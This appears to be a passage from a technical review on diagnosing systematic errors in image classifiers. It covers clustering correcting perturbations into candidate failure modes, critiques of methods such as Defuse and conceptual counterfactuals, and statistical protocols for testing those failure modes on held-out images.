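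Whether a direction causes errors on unaltered images depends on how far those images vary along it. Suppose a classifier mislabels an image after it moves 20 units along some direction, but real photographs differ by at most 1 unit along it. An attacker could use this direction on every photograph, but it would cause no errors on unaltered ones. If photographs of pale dogs were already 19 units along it, small differences between them would be enough to cause mistakes, and the direction would be useful for diagnosing those mistakes.

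Non-robust features vary between real photographs, but by definition they predict the correct label on average, so they may prevent more errors than they cause. In the checkerboard example, a classifier that used the pattern would make no mistakes until it was shown a dog with the cat's pattern. To link a non-robust feature to a systematic error, a developer would have to find the photographs in which it predicts the wrong class.

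Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness from VGG-F by training it further on a mixture of unaltered images and images with universal perturbations added. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and was 80.0% after a second round. The error rate on unaltered images rose slightly, which they say may be due to overfitting. If the shared directions had been a major cause of errors on unaltered images, we would expect this training to have reduced those errors.

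The analysis of boundary normals pooled all the validation images, whether or not CaffeNet had labelled them correctly, so normals that line up across the whole set describe the classifier in general. It leaves open whether mistakes of the same kind share a cause. A shared cause would be more plausible if the perturbations that correct one kind of mistake resembled each other more than they resembled the perturbations of correctly labelled images with the same pair of labels, after allowing for the opposite sign.

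## How are perturbations grouped into candidate failure modes?

Suppose a developer has several hundred photographs of dogs that a classifier labelled "cat" and wants to know whether a few common causes lie behind them. Correcting perturbations are the obvious thing to compare, since each one is a change that would have removed an actual mistake. Grouping them takes eight steps:

1. Select the errors, and discard images whose "true" label is doubtful.
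2. Compute a correcting perturbation for each error, with the true label as the target.
3. Choose how to represent the perturbations, for example as changes to pixels or to the network's activations.
4. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction counts.
5. Choose a measure of similarity, usually the cosine.
6. Cluster the vectors.
7. Check whether the clusters survive small changes to the data and the method.
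8. Ask people to describe what the members of each cluster have in common.

Each description from the last step is a candidate failure mode. None of the closest studies follows all eight steps.

*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) defines "hypocritical examples" as misclassified images that the classifier labels correctly after a small change, and reports that they are easy to find. We therefore learn little about an error from knowing that it has a small correction, and any useful information has to come from comparing corrections.

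### Four ways to represent a perturbation

The simplest way to represent a perturbation is as a list of pixel changes. This needs no further model, but it separates the perturbations of two pale dogs if the dogs stand in different halves of the frame. Much of the list is also noise. Menn and colleagues point out that the noise in different perturbations has almost no similarity, which makes the perturbations as a whole less similar.

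An analyst can instead run the original and the altered image through the network and subtract the outputs of one layer. A late layer may respond similarly to a pale coat wherever the dog stands. However, attacks also disturb late layers the most. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues compared the activations of images before and after attacks on five ImageNet networks in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The similarity fell from layer to layer, and in the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet it was close to 0.2 for two of the attacks. Those two attacks don't look for the smallest perturbation, so minimal perturbations would probably disturb the activations less.

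The third option is to encode both images with a generative model and subtract one latent code from the other. The result depends on what the encoder preserves. The fourth is to describe the correction as amounts of named concepts, such as "more snow". People can read this description directly, but it limits the analysis to concepts chosen in advance.

### An example with six perturbations

Imagine six dogs that a classifier labelled "cat". We describe each correcting perturbation with two numbers, the first for how much it darkens the coat and the second for how much it sharpens the picture:

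A = (4, 1), B = (8, 1), C = (0.5, 0), D = (1, 4), E = (0, 0.5), F = (3, 3)

Comparing these vectors by ordinary distance puts small corrections together, even when they do different things. C and E are the closest pair, 0.71 apart, although C only darkens and E only sharpens. A and B both mainly darken, but they are 4 apart.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of length. For A and B, we multiply the matching entries and add them up (4 × 8 + 1 × 1 = 33), then divide by the product of the two lengths (√17 × √65 = 33.24), which gives 0.99. The similarities for all the pairs are:

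| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| E | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.71 |
| F | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1 |

A, B and C form a darkening group, and D and E form a sharpening group. F is equally similar to both groups (0.79 to each group's average direction), perhaps because it corrects a blurred photograph of a pale dog.

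Spherical k-means, a common clustering method for directions, assigns each vector to the group whose average direction is most similar, recalculates the averages and repeats until no vector moves. With two groups here, F can end up in either one, depending on the starting point, because it shifts the average of the group it joins towards itself and then stays there. F joins D's group if E is left out, and joins A and B if C is left out. The groups A-B-C and D-E are otherwise unchanged, so an analyst should describe them without F.

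### Checking and describing real clusters

Real perturbations are much less alike than these. An image with 150,528 numbers has so many dimensions that two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.003 of zero. Suppose a shared pattern makes up 10% of each perturbation's squared length, and the rest is unrelated across images. Two perturbations from the same group then have a similarity of only 0.1. But the averages of two separate sets of 100 have a similarity of 0.92, because the unrelated parts mostly cancel. So one useful stability check is to split the errors randomly in half, cluster each half, and compare the clusters' average directions.

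One way to check the groups is to repeat the grouping with another attack, another representation and a retrained network. Checks are most important for small clusters. According to *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), methods that cluster a classifier's errors can overfit to a few mispredicted images, particularly when the test set is small or the classifier makes few mistakes on it.

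The groups also depend on the clustering method. K-means puts every error in a group, even scattered errors that have nothing in common. DBSCAN forms groups only where points are dense and can leave the rest out. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 combinations of methods on errors with deliberately introduced causes, such as poor lighting. The best combination took features from a pretrained network, compressed them with UMAP and clustered them with DBSCAN. On average, 94.3% of the images in a group had the same cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. The study grouped images, though, and the same methods might do worse on perturbations.

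*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes a test of the last step, in which 19 PhD students saw 5, 10 or 15 random images from a cluster and had to identify what the images had in common. Attaoui and colleagues, whose earlier work included the test, report that five images were enough. But the questionnaire offered a fixed set of answers, and choosing the right answer is easier than thinking of it. People are also good at finding patterns in random collections. To check for this, a developer could mix in groups of randomly chosen errors, without telling the people describing them which groups are random, and see whether those groups get equally confident descriptions.

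### Parallel corrections in a linear classifier

Even a perfectly tight, stable cluster may say nothing about causes. Take the two-pixel linear classifier from earlier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and let a positive score mean "cat". Three dogs get positive scores:

| Image | Score | Correcting perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 20 | (−2.4, −3.2) |
| (5, 0) | 10 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

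The second dog has only its first pixel lit, perhaps because of a pale coat, and the third has only its second pixel lit, perhaps because of an overexposed background. The two images have a cosine similarity of 0, but their corrections have a similarity of 1. Every other pair of corrections for dogs that this classifier labels "cat" also has a similarity of 1, since they are all multiples of w.

The problem is that the perturbations that flip correctly labelled dogs lie along the same line as the corrections, in the opposite direction. They match the corrections exactly after we reverse the sign, so the errors are no more alike than the correct predictions are.

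The same problem arises in the feature space where Chowdhury and colleagues compute their paths, because the boundary between two classes is flat there too. The shortest correction from "cat" to "dog" has the same direction for every image, so clustering these corrections would be pointless. The directions can differ if the analyst searches for the perturbation in pixels and then records how the features changed, because many different feature changes close the same gap between two class scores.

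*Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) used a single image to find latent directions that can flip a classifier's decisions across an entire dataset. Like a universal perturbation, such a direction can work on images that have little in common, so errors flipped by the same direction don't necessarily share a cause.

### Clusters that repeat the class labels

With many classes, clustering can produce well-separated groups that only correspond to pairs of confused labels. For example, a linear classifier for cats, dogs and foxes might have three perpendicular weight vectors of equal length. The correction from "cat" to "dog" then always points along w_dog − w_cat, and the correction from "cat" to "fox" along w_fox − w_cat. All the cat-to-dog corrections have a similarity of 1 with each other and 0.5 with the cat-to-fox corrections, which are also identical in direction.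 A clustering algorithm would separate the two groups perfectly, but the developer would learn only which classes the classifier confuses, which a table of errors already shows.

Deep networks show the same tendency. *ROOM* (2022) found that targeted perturbations, including some for CIFAR-10, were more similar when the images had the same original and target classes than when these class pairs differed. Mikriukov and colleagues used three different attacks to push 50 images from each of eight ImageNet classes towards each of the other seven. They broke the resulting changes inside the networks down into a few component directions, which depended mostly on the target class and were similar across starting classes and attacks.

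A correcting perturbation targets the true class, so corrections for all misclassified dogs should share some dog-related component, whether the classifier called them cats, wolves or sofas. To keep this component from determining the groups, we can cluster separately within each pair of true and predicted labels, such as dogs classified as cats.

Grouping within pairs can separate errors that share a cause, because one cause can produce several kinds of wrong label. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) clusters errors by heatmaps, which show how much each unit in the network contributed to its output. In a test on a network that classified where eyes were looking, one cluster contained eyes that looked straight ahead, a direction missing from the training data. The network had labelled some of them "top centre" and others "top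 left". It also mislabelled other eyes as "top centre" because their angle was close to the threshold between two classes. Grouping within pairs would have separated these two causes but split the first one in two. An analyst can find such splits by clustering within pairs first and then checking whether groups from different pairs have the same description.

### Corrections made of concepts

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) expresses corrections in words from the start. If a classifier labels a zebra "African hunting dog", the explanation might be that more "stripes" would have corrected the label.

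They began with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities. For each concept, they collected 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, then trained a linear classifier on features from the network's second-to-last layer to distinguish the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. Two concepts were too hard to learn, which left 168.

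To explain a mistake on an image with features h and true class y, the method looks for the list of concept amounts w that minimises

L(y, h + wC) + 0.1‖w‖₁ + 0.01‖w‖₂

Here L is the classification loss, and C holds the concept directions. The other two terms keep the correction small, and the L1 term also favours using few concepts. The method makes the same trade-off as the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it measures size in concepts rather than pixels and doesn't require the label to change.

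Each amount is also limited, so the method can't add a concept that the image already contains, remove one that is absent, or add more of a concept than its example images show. Abid and colleagues show why the limits are needed, using a classifier trained on images of dogs only with water or with beds. When it mislabelled a dog that was already in water, the method's output without limits was to add both water and a bed. With the limits, the score for water dropped.

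For the main test, they trained 20 classifiers on five kinds of animal. In each training set, one animal appeared only with a particular object or setting, such as dogs with snow. They then took 50 mislabelled images of that animal without the snow and checked whether the method ranked "snow" among its top three concepts:

| Method | Planted concept in top three | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95% | 1.85 |
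| One concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% | 4.63 |
| Full method on classifiers without a planted fault | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |

The ranks are medians within each scenario, averaged over the 20 scenarios. When Abid and colleagues reduced the share of the animal's training images that contained the planted concept to about 20%, the method still identified the concept in most scenarios.

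This is strong evidence that the method can find what a classifier relies on, but weaker evidence that the named concept caused each mistake. In the scenario with elephants and buildings, the classifier mislabelled 18% of elephants with buildings and 28% of those without. On these figures, from only 50 images each, the missing building accounts for about a third of the mistakes on elephants without buildings, but the method put "building" in the top three for all of those mistakes. Adding a building would help the classifier recognise an elephant whether the mistake came from a missing building or a bad angle.

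The linear counterexample explains why this happens. Abid and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, and their method changes the features that feed into that layer. With two classes and no limits on the amount of each concept, every mistake of one kind would get the same concepts in the same proportions. Having five classes and limits adds some variation, but 50 mistakes by one classifier are still far from 50 independent pieces of evidence.

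The paper also has a batch mode, which finds the single list of amounts that best corrects many mistakes. This summarizes the group but relies on the assumption that the mistakes belong together. Abid and colleagues did not cluster the individual lists, which would have been the next step towards separating causes.

The explanations also depend on the list of concepts. When Abid and colleagues removed "bed" from the list, the method explained the mistakes on images of dogs without beds using "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", from which a person could probably guess the cause. When they removed "snow", the top five concepts were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", which are much less helpful. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023) makes the list easier to extend by deriving each concept's direction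 from text. The direction is the difference between the representations of a neutral phrase and one containing the concept's name in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space.

Two medical tests examined faults that had not been planted. One used a classifier for 114 skin conditions, whose training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 images of the lightest skin and only 24 of dark skin. For 23 of the 24 mistakes on dark skin with this condition, the method ranked "dark skin" among the top three concepts to remove. The other used a chest X-ray classifier trained only on frontal views. For all 150 misclassified side views, the method ranked "lateral view" as the top concept to remove.

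Both results are plausible, and clinicians confirmed that the explanations made sense. But Abid and colleagues chose the groups before running the method, so it was used to describe known groups rather than discover new ones.

### Clustering the changes themselves

Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, come closest to the procedure because they cluster changes rather than images. They studied a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. The data comprised 29,468 images, divided into training, validation and test sets. Their method, Concept Directions via Latent Clustering (CDLC), works as follows:

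1. For each training image, a diffusion model produces a counterfactual for every diagnosis other than the predicted one.
2. An encoder turns the original and the counterfactual into latent codes, each with 4,096 numbers.
3. The method subtracts the original's code from the counterfactual's and divides the difference by its length.
4. For each target diagnosis, spherical k-means clusters the differences.
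5. The average direction of each cluster becomes a "concept direction", which the researchers add to the codes of test images to see what it changes.

The number of clusters was chosen with the silhouette score, which compares how close each vector is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. This gave five to eight clusters per diagnosis. One direction for melanoma, for example, darkened the centre of the lesion and gave it a purplish hue.

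Varshney and colleagues didn't select mistakes, as a search for systematic errors would, so their clusters mix correct and incorrect predictions. They also ran the diffusion model with fixed settings instead of searching for the smallest change.

The class-pair problem also applies here, because all the changes that lead to "melanoma" go into one analysis, whether the classifier originally labeled the image a mole or a carcinoma. Each target has seven possible original labels, and some of the five to eight clusters might just correspond to those labels. The paper doesn't break the clusters down by original label, so we can't tell whether they do.

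The six directions that the paper presents in detail had success rates between 70.5% and 85.4% on test images. Varshney and colleagues count any rise in the target's probability as a success, even from 1% to 2%, although they write that their directions "reliably flipped classifier predictions". They give no rate for random directions, which might raise the probability about half the time. The success rate also depends on how far they moved each image. For the direction they call "white structures with irregular vessels", it was 51.5% at the smallest step they tried and 70.5% at the largest. For all six directions, the rate in the main results is the highest they measured on the test images.

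Another of their measurements suggests that many of the rises were small. For squamous cell carcinoma, the diagnosis the white structures belong to, at least one of the five directions raised the probability by 5 percentage points or more for only 41% of test images. For benign keratosis, the figure was 85%.

The clusters are less distinct than their names suggest. The eight directions for melanoma had an average cosine similarity of 0.68, and the averages for the other five diagnoses ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would have similarities close to 0. The clusters therefore seem to be variations on one common direction, and subtracting the overall average might make their differences easier to see.

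Some of what the directions share may come from the diffusion model. Many added pink or purple whatever the target diagnosis, and Varshney and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model is biased towards these hues, though the classifier or the disease could also be responsible. They say they don't treat colour changes alone as concepts, but five of their six concept names mention a colour. Testing the directions on grey images, which they leave to future work, would help settle where the colour changes come from.

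Changing the encoder also changed the patterns. With a second encoder, the direction shown for melanoma darkened the edge of the lesion instead of the centre. For basal cell carcinoma, one encoder gave a reddish core with blue-grey dots, and the other gave paler lesions with softer borders. Changing the number of clusters changed the directions but made little difference to how strongly the best ones affected the classifier. That is acceptable if the aim is to influence a prediction, but a developer who wants a list of causes would get a different list for each setting. Dermatologists have not yet reviewed the patterns.

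### Defuse

*Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) uses groups of errors to diagnose and repair a classifier, but it clusters the altered images rather than the changes that produced them. *DifCluE* (2025) also starts from images. It clusters the codes of the original inputs, then looks for a change that leads to each cluster.

Defuse begins with a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses images into short codes and redraws images from them. It encodes each training image, adds a little random noise to the code, redraws the image and runs the classifier on the result. If the predicted label differs from the original image's true label, Defuse keeps the redrawn image. For MNIST, it did this 500 times per image and kept at most 100 results.

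This procedure doesn't search for the smallest change, and its noise doesn't depend on the classifier. Slack and colleagues drew the noise from a Beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1, and with their settings nearly all values are close to 0.5. If the software adds these values as the published pseudocode describes, every code moves in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between two such changes. If it first centres the noise on zero, the directions are random. Either way, clustering the changes would reveal little, so it makes sense to cluster the images.

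The clustering is based on the idea that mistakes are concentrated in certain parts of the latent space, which Slack and colleagues call misclassification regions. Each region is a set of images whose codes lie within some distance of a central point, and the classifier must mislabel more than a chosen share of them. Slack and colleagues set that share at half.

Defuse finds these regions by fitting a Gaussian mixture, which treats the codes as draws from several bell-shaped clouds. The number of clouds is unknown, so Defuse uses a Dirichlet-process prior, which sets each cloud's share as if by breaking a stick of length 1. The first cloud gets some fraction of the stick, the second gets a fraction of what remains, and so on. If each cloud got half of the remainder, the shares would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, with the seventh below 0.01. Defuse allows up to 100 clouds and discards those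 with a share below 0.01, so the data largely determine how many are left.

People then reviewed the clusters. For MNIST and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), five paid workers labelled each of ten images per cluster, and the majority vote set each image's label. If the classifier disagreed with these labels on more than half of the images, the cluster counted as a misclassification region and received a single correct label. The researchers reviewed the German traffic signs themselves because few workers would know all 43 types.

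Of the 114 clusters across the three datasets, 33 passed this review. One of these contained thin 6s that the classifier labeled as 1s, and another contained 50 km/h signs that it labeled as 80 km/h.

Some of these images were hard for people too. On average, 78.9% of workers chose the majority label for MNIST images in misclassification regions, compared with 87.2% for images in other clusters. For SVHN, the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%. With five workers per image, an average of 66.6% means that typically only three or four agreed, so some of the supposed errors may be redrawn digits with no clear right answer.

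For the repair, Slack and colleagues drew 256 new images from each region to train on and another 256 to test on. They continued training the classifier on the original data plus these images, and tried 17 different weights for the new images. For comparison, they also trained on individually labelled altered images without using the regions:

| | MNIST | SVHN | German signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters before review | 44 | 32 | 38 |
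| Misclassification regions | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Accuracy in the regions, before repair | 29.1% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| Accuracy in the regions, trained without regions | 58.3% | 65.4% | not tested |
| Accuracy in the regions, trained with regions | 96.4% | 99.9% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary test accuracy, before repair | 98.3% | 93.2% | 98.7% |
| Ordinary test accuracy, after repair with regions | 99.1% | 92.8% | 97.7% |

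Slack and colleagues conclude that Defuse corrects the faults with little effect on ordinary accuracy. For the traffic signs, though, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 97.7%, so mistakes on the 6,315 test images rose from about 82 to 145. The improvement on MNIST doesn't depend on the clusters, because training without the regions also reached 99.1%.

The comparison inside the regions also favours Defuse. Defuse's training and test images come from the same regions, while the alternative trained on a broader mixture. The alternative may also have trained on far fewer images. If the workers labelled ten images in each of the 44 MNIST clusters, it had at most 440, whereas Defuse drew 4,864 from its 19 regions.

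For SVHN and the traffic signs, Slack and colleagues also divided each cloud's variance by 100 before sampling from it, so that all the images would belong to one class. The test images must therefore have been very similar to the training images. High accuracy on them shows that the classifier learned to label a narrow range of generated images. Slack and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired classifier makes fewer mistakes on real thin 6s or new photographs of 50 km/h signs.

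## How can a candidate failure mode be tested on new images?

Suppose a developer has grouped the correcting perturbations for dogs that a classifier labelled "cat", and someone has described one group as "pale dogs". Before testing this candidate failure mode, the developer has to decide what the test should establish, because "it generalises" can mean four different things:

- The perturbation works on new images. Adding the group's average perturbation to held-out errors changes their labels to "dog".
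- The property predicts errors. The classifier mislabels unaltered held-out photographs of pale dogs more often than those of other dogs.
- The pattern appears elsewhere. Another network also mislabels pale dogs more often, or the same network does so on photographs from another source.
- Removing the suspected cause removes the errors. The extra mistakes disappear when someone darkens the coats or retrains the classifier with more pale dogs.

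Paleness counts as a systematic error only if it raises the error rate on unaltered photographs. The error doesn't have to appear in other networks, since a developer may need to fix one that only a single network makes.

### A perturbation that works without predicting errors

A developer might have 1,000 held-out photographs of dogs, 200 of them pale. If the classifier labels 100 of the 1,000 "cat" and 20 of those show pale dogs, the error rate is 10% for pale dogs (20 of 200) and 10% for the others (80 of 800). Paleness is then not confirmed as a failure mode, even if adding the average perturbation to the 100 misclassified photographs changes 90 of the labels to "dog".

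This could happen if the perturbation darkens the coat slightly and also adds a faint texture that the classifier treats as evidence for "dog". The person who described the group noticed the darkening, but the texture changed the labels. The perturbation shows a real weakness in the classifier that affects many images, as universal perturbations do, but the person's description of that weakness is wrong.

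### Before looking at the held-out errors

The developer has to split the data before computing any perturbations, because groups always look different on the data that formed them. For example, if we draw 100 random numbers from a single bell-shaped distribution and divide them at the median, the averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. A standard t-test will give a value of about 13, where 2 usually counts as significant, even though all the numbers came from the same distribution. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls testing groups on the data that formed them "double dipping".

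Splitting the data is not enough. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated data with no real groups, clustered one part and assigned the rest to the nearest clusters. The standard test still gave far too many false positives on the second part. In the example above, splitting 100 new numbers at the same dividing line would again produce two groups whose averages differ by about 1.6 standard deviations.

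Sorting held-out images by their correcting perturbations would be even worse. Only errors have correcting perturbations, so every image in the group would be an error. Group membership has to come from something that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a person's judgement that the dog is pale. A suitable protocol is:

1. Divide the labelled images at random into a discovery set and a test set, leaving out any images the classifier trained on. Keep photographs of the same dog together.
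2. Compute, group and interpret the perturbations using only the discovery set.
3. Write down every property on the list, with examples of borderline cases and the smallest difference in error rate that would matter.
4. Have people label the test images for each property without seeing the classifier's predictions.
5. Have people check the true labels, again without seeing the predictions.
6. Compare the classifier's error rates on test images with and without each property.

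Writing down the property is hard because people often describe the same group of images differently. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where a network failed to detect objects such as skis or broccoli. For groups from two algorithms designed to find such failures, the three students who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time and all disagreed 30% of the time. One group can therefore lead to several hypotheses, each of which needs its own test.

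The wording can also be too vague. Johnson and colleagues give the example of stop signs "far away from the camera", which doesn't specify a distance. Without a written rule for what counts as pale, someone who knows that the classifier labelled a beige dog "cat" may be more willing to call the dog pale, which would create the association the test is meant to detect.

### A worked example

Suppose the test set has 1,000 images of dogs, and the classifier makes 100 errors:

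| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale dogs | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Other dogs | 920 | 80 | 8.7% |

The difference is 16.3 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75/80 + 0.087 × 0.913/920) = 0.049

so the 95% interval is 16.3 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or from 6.6 to 26.0 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 80 pale dogs. If the 100 errors were scattered at random over the 1,000 images, 80 images would contain 8 of them on average, and 20 or more only about 4 times in 100,000.

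Suppose paleness was one of ten patterns on the developer's list. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that eight tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. For ten independent tests, the chance is 40%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each pattern has to pass at 0.5%. Paleness passes easily, at 0.004%. The corresponding interval widens to between 2.5 and 30.1 points, so the fault is probably real but could be quite small. If only 14 of the errors had been on pale dogs, the chance of so many would have been 2.2%, which is low enough for a single test but not for one of ten.

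The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the ten patterns by the strength of their evidence, compares the strongest with 0.5%, the next with 1% and so on up to 5%, and accepts every pattern down to the last one that passes. The 2.2% pattern would pass if at least four others had stronger evidence. The procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted patterns rather than the chance of any false alarm. These two quantities are equal when no pattern is real, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes for its simulated audits of 26 groups.

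Patterns can also overlap, as "pale dogs" and "dogs on pale sofas" might. Cherian and Candès (2023) account for this in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* by resampling the held-out data many times and recording how far the group estimates move from their original values, scaled for group size. They use the largest deviation in each resample to set a margin that covers all the groups at once. A developer can then look for the worst group on the list without invalidating its interval.

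A pattern can pass all these tests and still be too small to matter. Chung and colleagues therefore also require a minimum effect size, which measures the difference relative to the variation within the two groups. Their formula gives 0.45 for the error rates above; by convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The classifier would have misclassified about 7 of the 80 pale dogs at the other dogs' error rate of 8.7%, so paleness is associated with about 13 extra errors. Eliminating those extra errors would only reduce the overall error rate from 10% to 8.7%.

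### Rare properties

The precision of the test depends mostly on the number of images with the property. With the error rates above, about 60 such images give a property an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. If 8% of images have the property, a random sample of 750 should be enough. The developer needs 6,000 images if 1% have it and 60,000 if 0.1% do, and people must check every image for the property.

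Searching for matching images takes fewer resources. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs by their similarity to each description, looked through the top-ranked ones and kept up to 40 that matched. They found fewer than 15 matches for 44 of their 180 descriptions and left those 44 out of the accuracy analysis. If examples of the rarest failures are also the hardest to find, this cutoff will exclude many of those failures.

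Search results are also not a random sample. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP favours clear, unobstructed views. Because this bias could hide a drop in detection of up to 30 percentage points, they compared each searched-for group with a sample of the whole class retrieved in the same way, rather than with all the broccoli images.

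That comparison doesn't remove the problem entirely. Ranking the images a different way for five descriptions lowered the network's accuracy on the matching images from 47% to 30%. A random sample is the better choice if a developer can obtain one.

### Wrong labels among the errors

Some apparent errors, including some of ResNet-101's on ImageNet, are really wrong labels in the dataset. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), people who reviewed several models' supposed mistakes also found some that could not be judged right or wrong.

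Misclassified images are more likely to have wrong labels than images in the dataset as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new labels to check the quarter of validation images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and found that 28% had a wrong label. Among images that all 66 tested supervised classifiers misclassified, 61% had a wrong label. A developer who concentrates on errors that persist across classifiers may therefore study mostly labeling mistakes.

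Wrong labels could overturn the result for pale dogs. Suppose that 28 of the 100 errors have wrong labels, and that 12 of these are among the 20 errors on pale dogs, perhaps because the annotators often mistook pale foxes for dogs. Once we remove the mislabelled images, the classifier is wrong on 8 of 68 pale dogs (11.8%) and 64 of 904 others (7.1%). The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 12.5, so we can no longer tell whether paleness affects the error rate.

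Rechecking only the errors would make the classifier look better than it is, because some of its predictions match wrong labels. Guo's figures imply that about 5% of the images that ResNet-50 classified "correctly" were also mislabelled. Label checkers should therefore see both errors and correct predictions, without knowing which is which. They also need time and clear class definitions, since Volkov and colleagues had to revise their guidelines repeatedly as they found new borderline cases.

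*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) uses experts to sort a model's remaining ImageNet mistakes by type and severity. This would help a developer decide which confirmed patterns to fix first, since mistaking one terrier for another is usually less serious than mistaking a dog for a cat.

### Choosing what to compare with

Comparing pale dogs with all other dogs shows whether paleness predicts errors, but not whether paleness is just a sign that an image is difficult. To find out, the developer can pair each misclassified dog with a correctly classified dog that is equally close to the boundary, meaning that the perturbation that flips the second dog to "cat" is about as large as the one that corrects the first. If 20 of the 100 errors but only 8 of their partners are pale, paleness is associated with being on the wrong side of the boundary. If 19 of the partners are also pale, it is associated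 mainly with being close to the boundary.

This comparison can hide a real cause, though. If paleness moves many dogs towards the boundary but only some of them across it, pale dogs will be common on both sides. A developer should therefore use the comparison to learn how much paleness helps predict errors once perturbation size is known, and not reject the pattern just because the difference is small.

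Randomly formed groups test something else, namely whether the grouping helped at all. The developer mixes random groups of errors in with the real ones, has the same people describe them and tests all the descriptions in the same way. Johnson and colleagues did this, counting a description as correct if the network's accuracy on new matching images was at least 20 points lower than on the class sample:

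| How the groups were formed | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

PlaneSpot and Domino cluster images using the network's mistakes, without perturbations. Only Domino outperformed random groups by a statistically significant margin. More than a third of the descriptions based on random errors were correct, so one confirmed pattern is weak evidence that a grouping method works.

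Some of the correct descriptions may also be due to chance, because the samples were small. If a network detects 80% of the objects both in a group and in the class as a whole, a sample of 15 images from the group will still show a gap of 20 points or more about 6% of the time.

### Published criteria

When researchers plant a fault themselves, they know which images it affects and can score a method directly. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define a blind spot as a set of images that share a concept people can understand and on which the classifier performs significantly worse. They use four measures:

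- Precision is the share of a returned group that lies inside a planted blind spot. A group belongs to the blind spot if its precision is at least 0.8.
- Recall is the share of the blind spot that is covered by all the groups belonging to it. The method has found the blind spot if recall is at least 0.8.
- The discovery rate is the share of planted blind spots that the method finds.
- The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no blind spot.

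Suppose the planted blind spot consists of 100 images of zebras, and a method returns three groups, in order of importance. The first has 40 images, including 36 zebras. The second has 30, including 9 zebras. The third has 50, including 45 zebras that aren't in the other groups. The first and third groups each have a precision of 0.9 and together cover 81 zebras, so the method has found the blind spot. The second group has a precision of 0.3 and counts as a false discovery, which makes the false discovery rate one in three.

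Combining the groups prevents the score from falling just because a method returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that recall depends heavily on how we match groups, because they can split or merge in this way, and that earlier studies have mostly reported precision for the top-ranked images instead. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses the ten images most typical of each group and the share of the whole group that comes from the matching true group.

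These scores depend on which fault the researchers plant. Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots by mislabelling training images. With real photographs, the classifier learned all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 cases, so they first had to check that each one existed. Even after they lowered both thresholds to 0.5, the best method's discovery rate on real photographs was 0.48, compared with 0.88 on simple artificial images.

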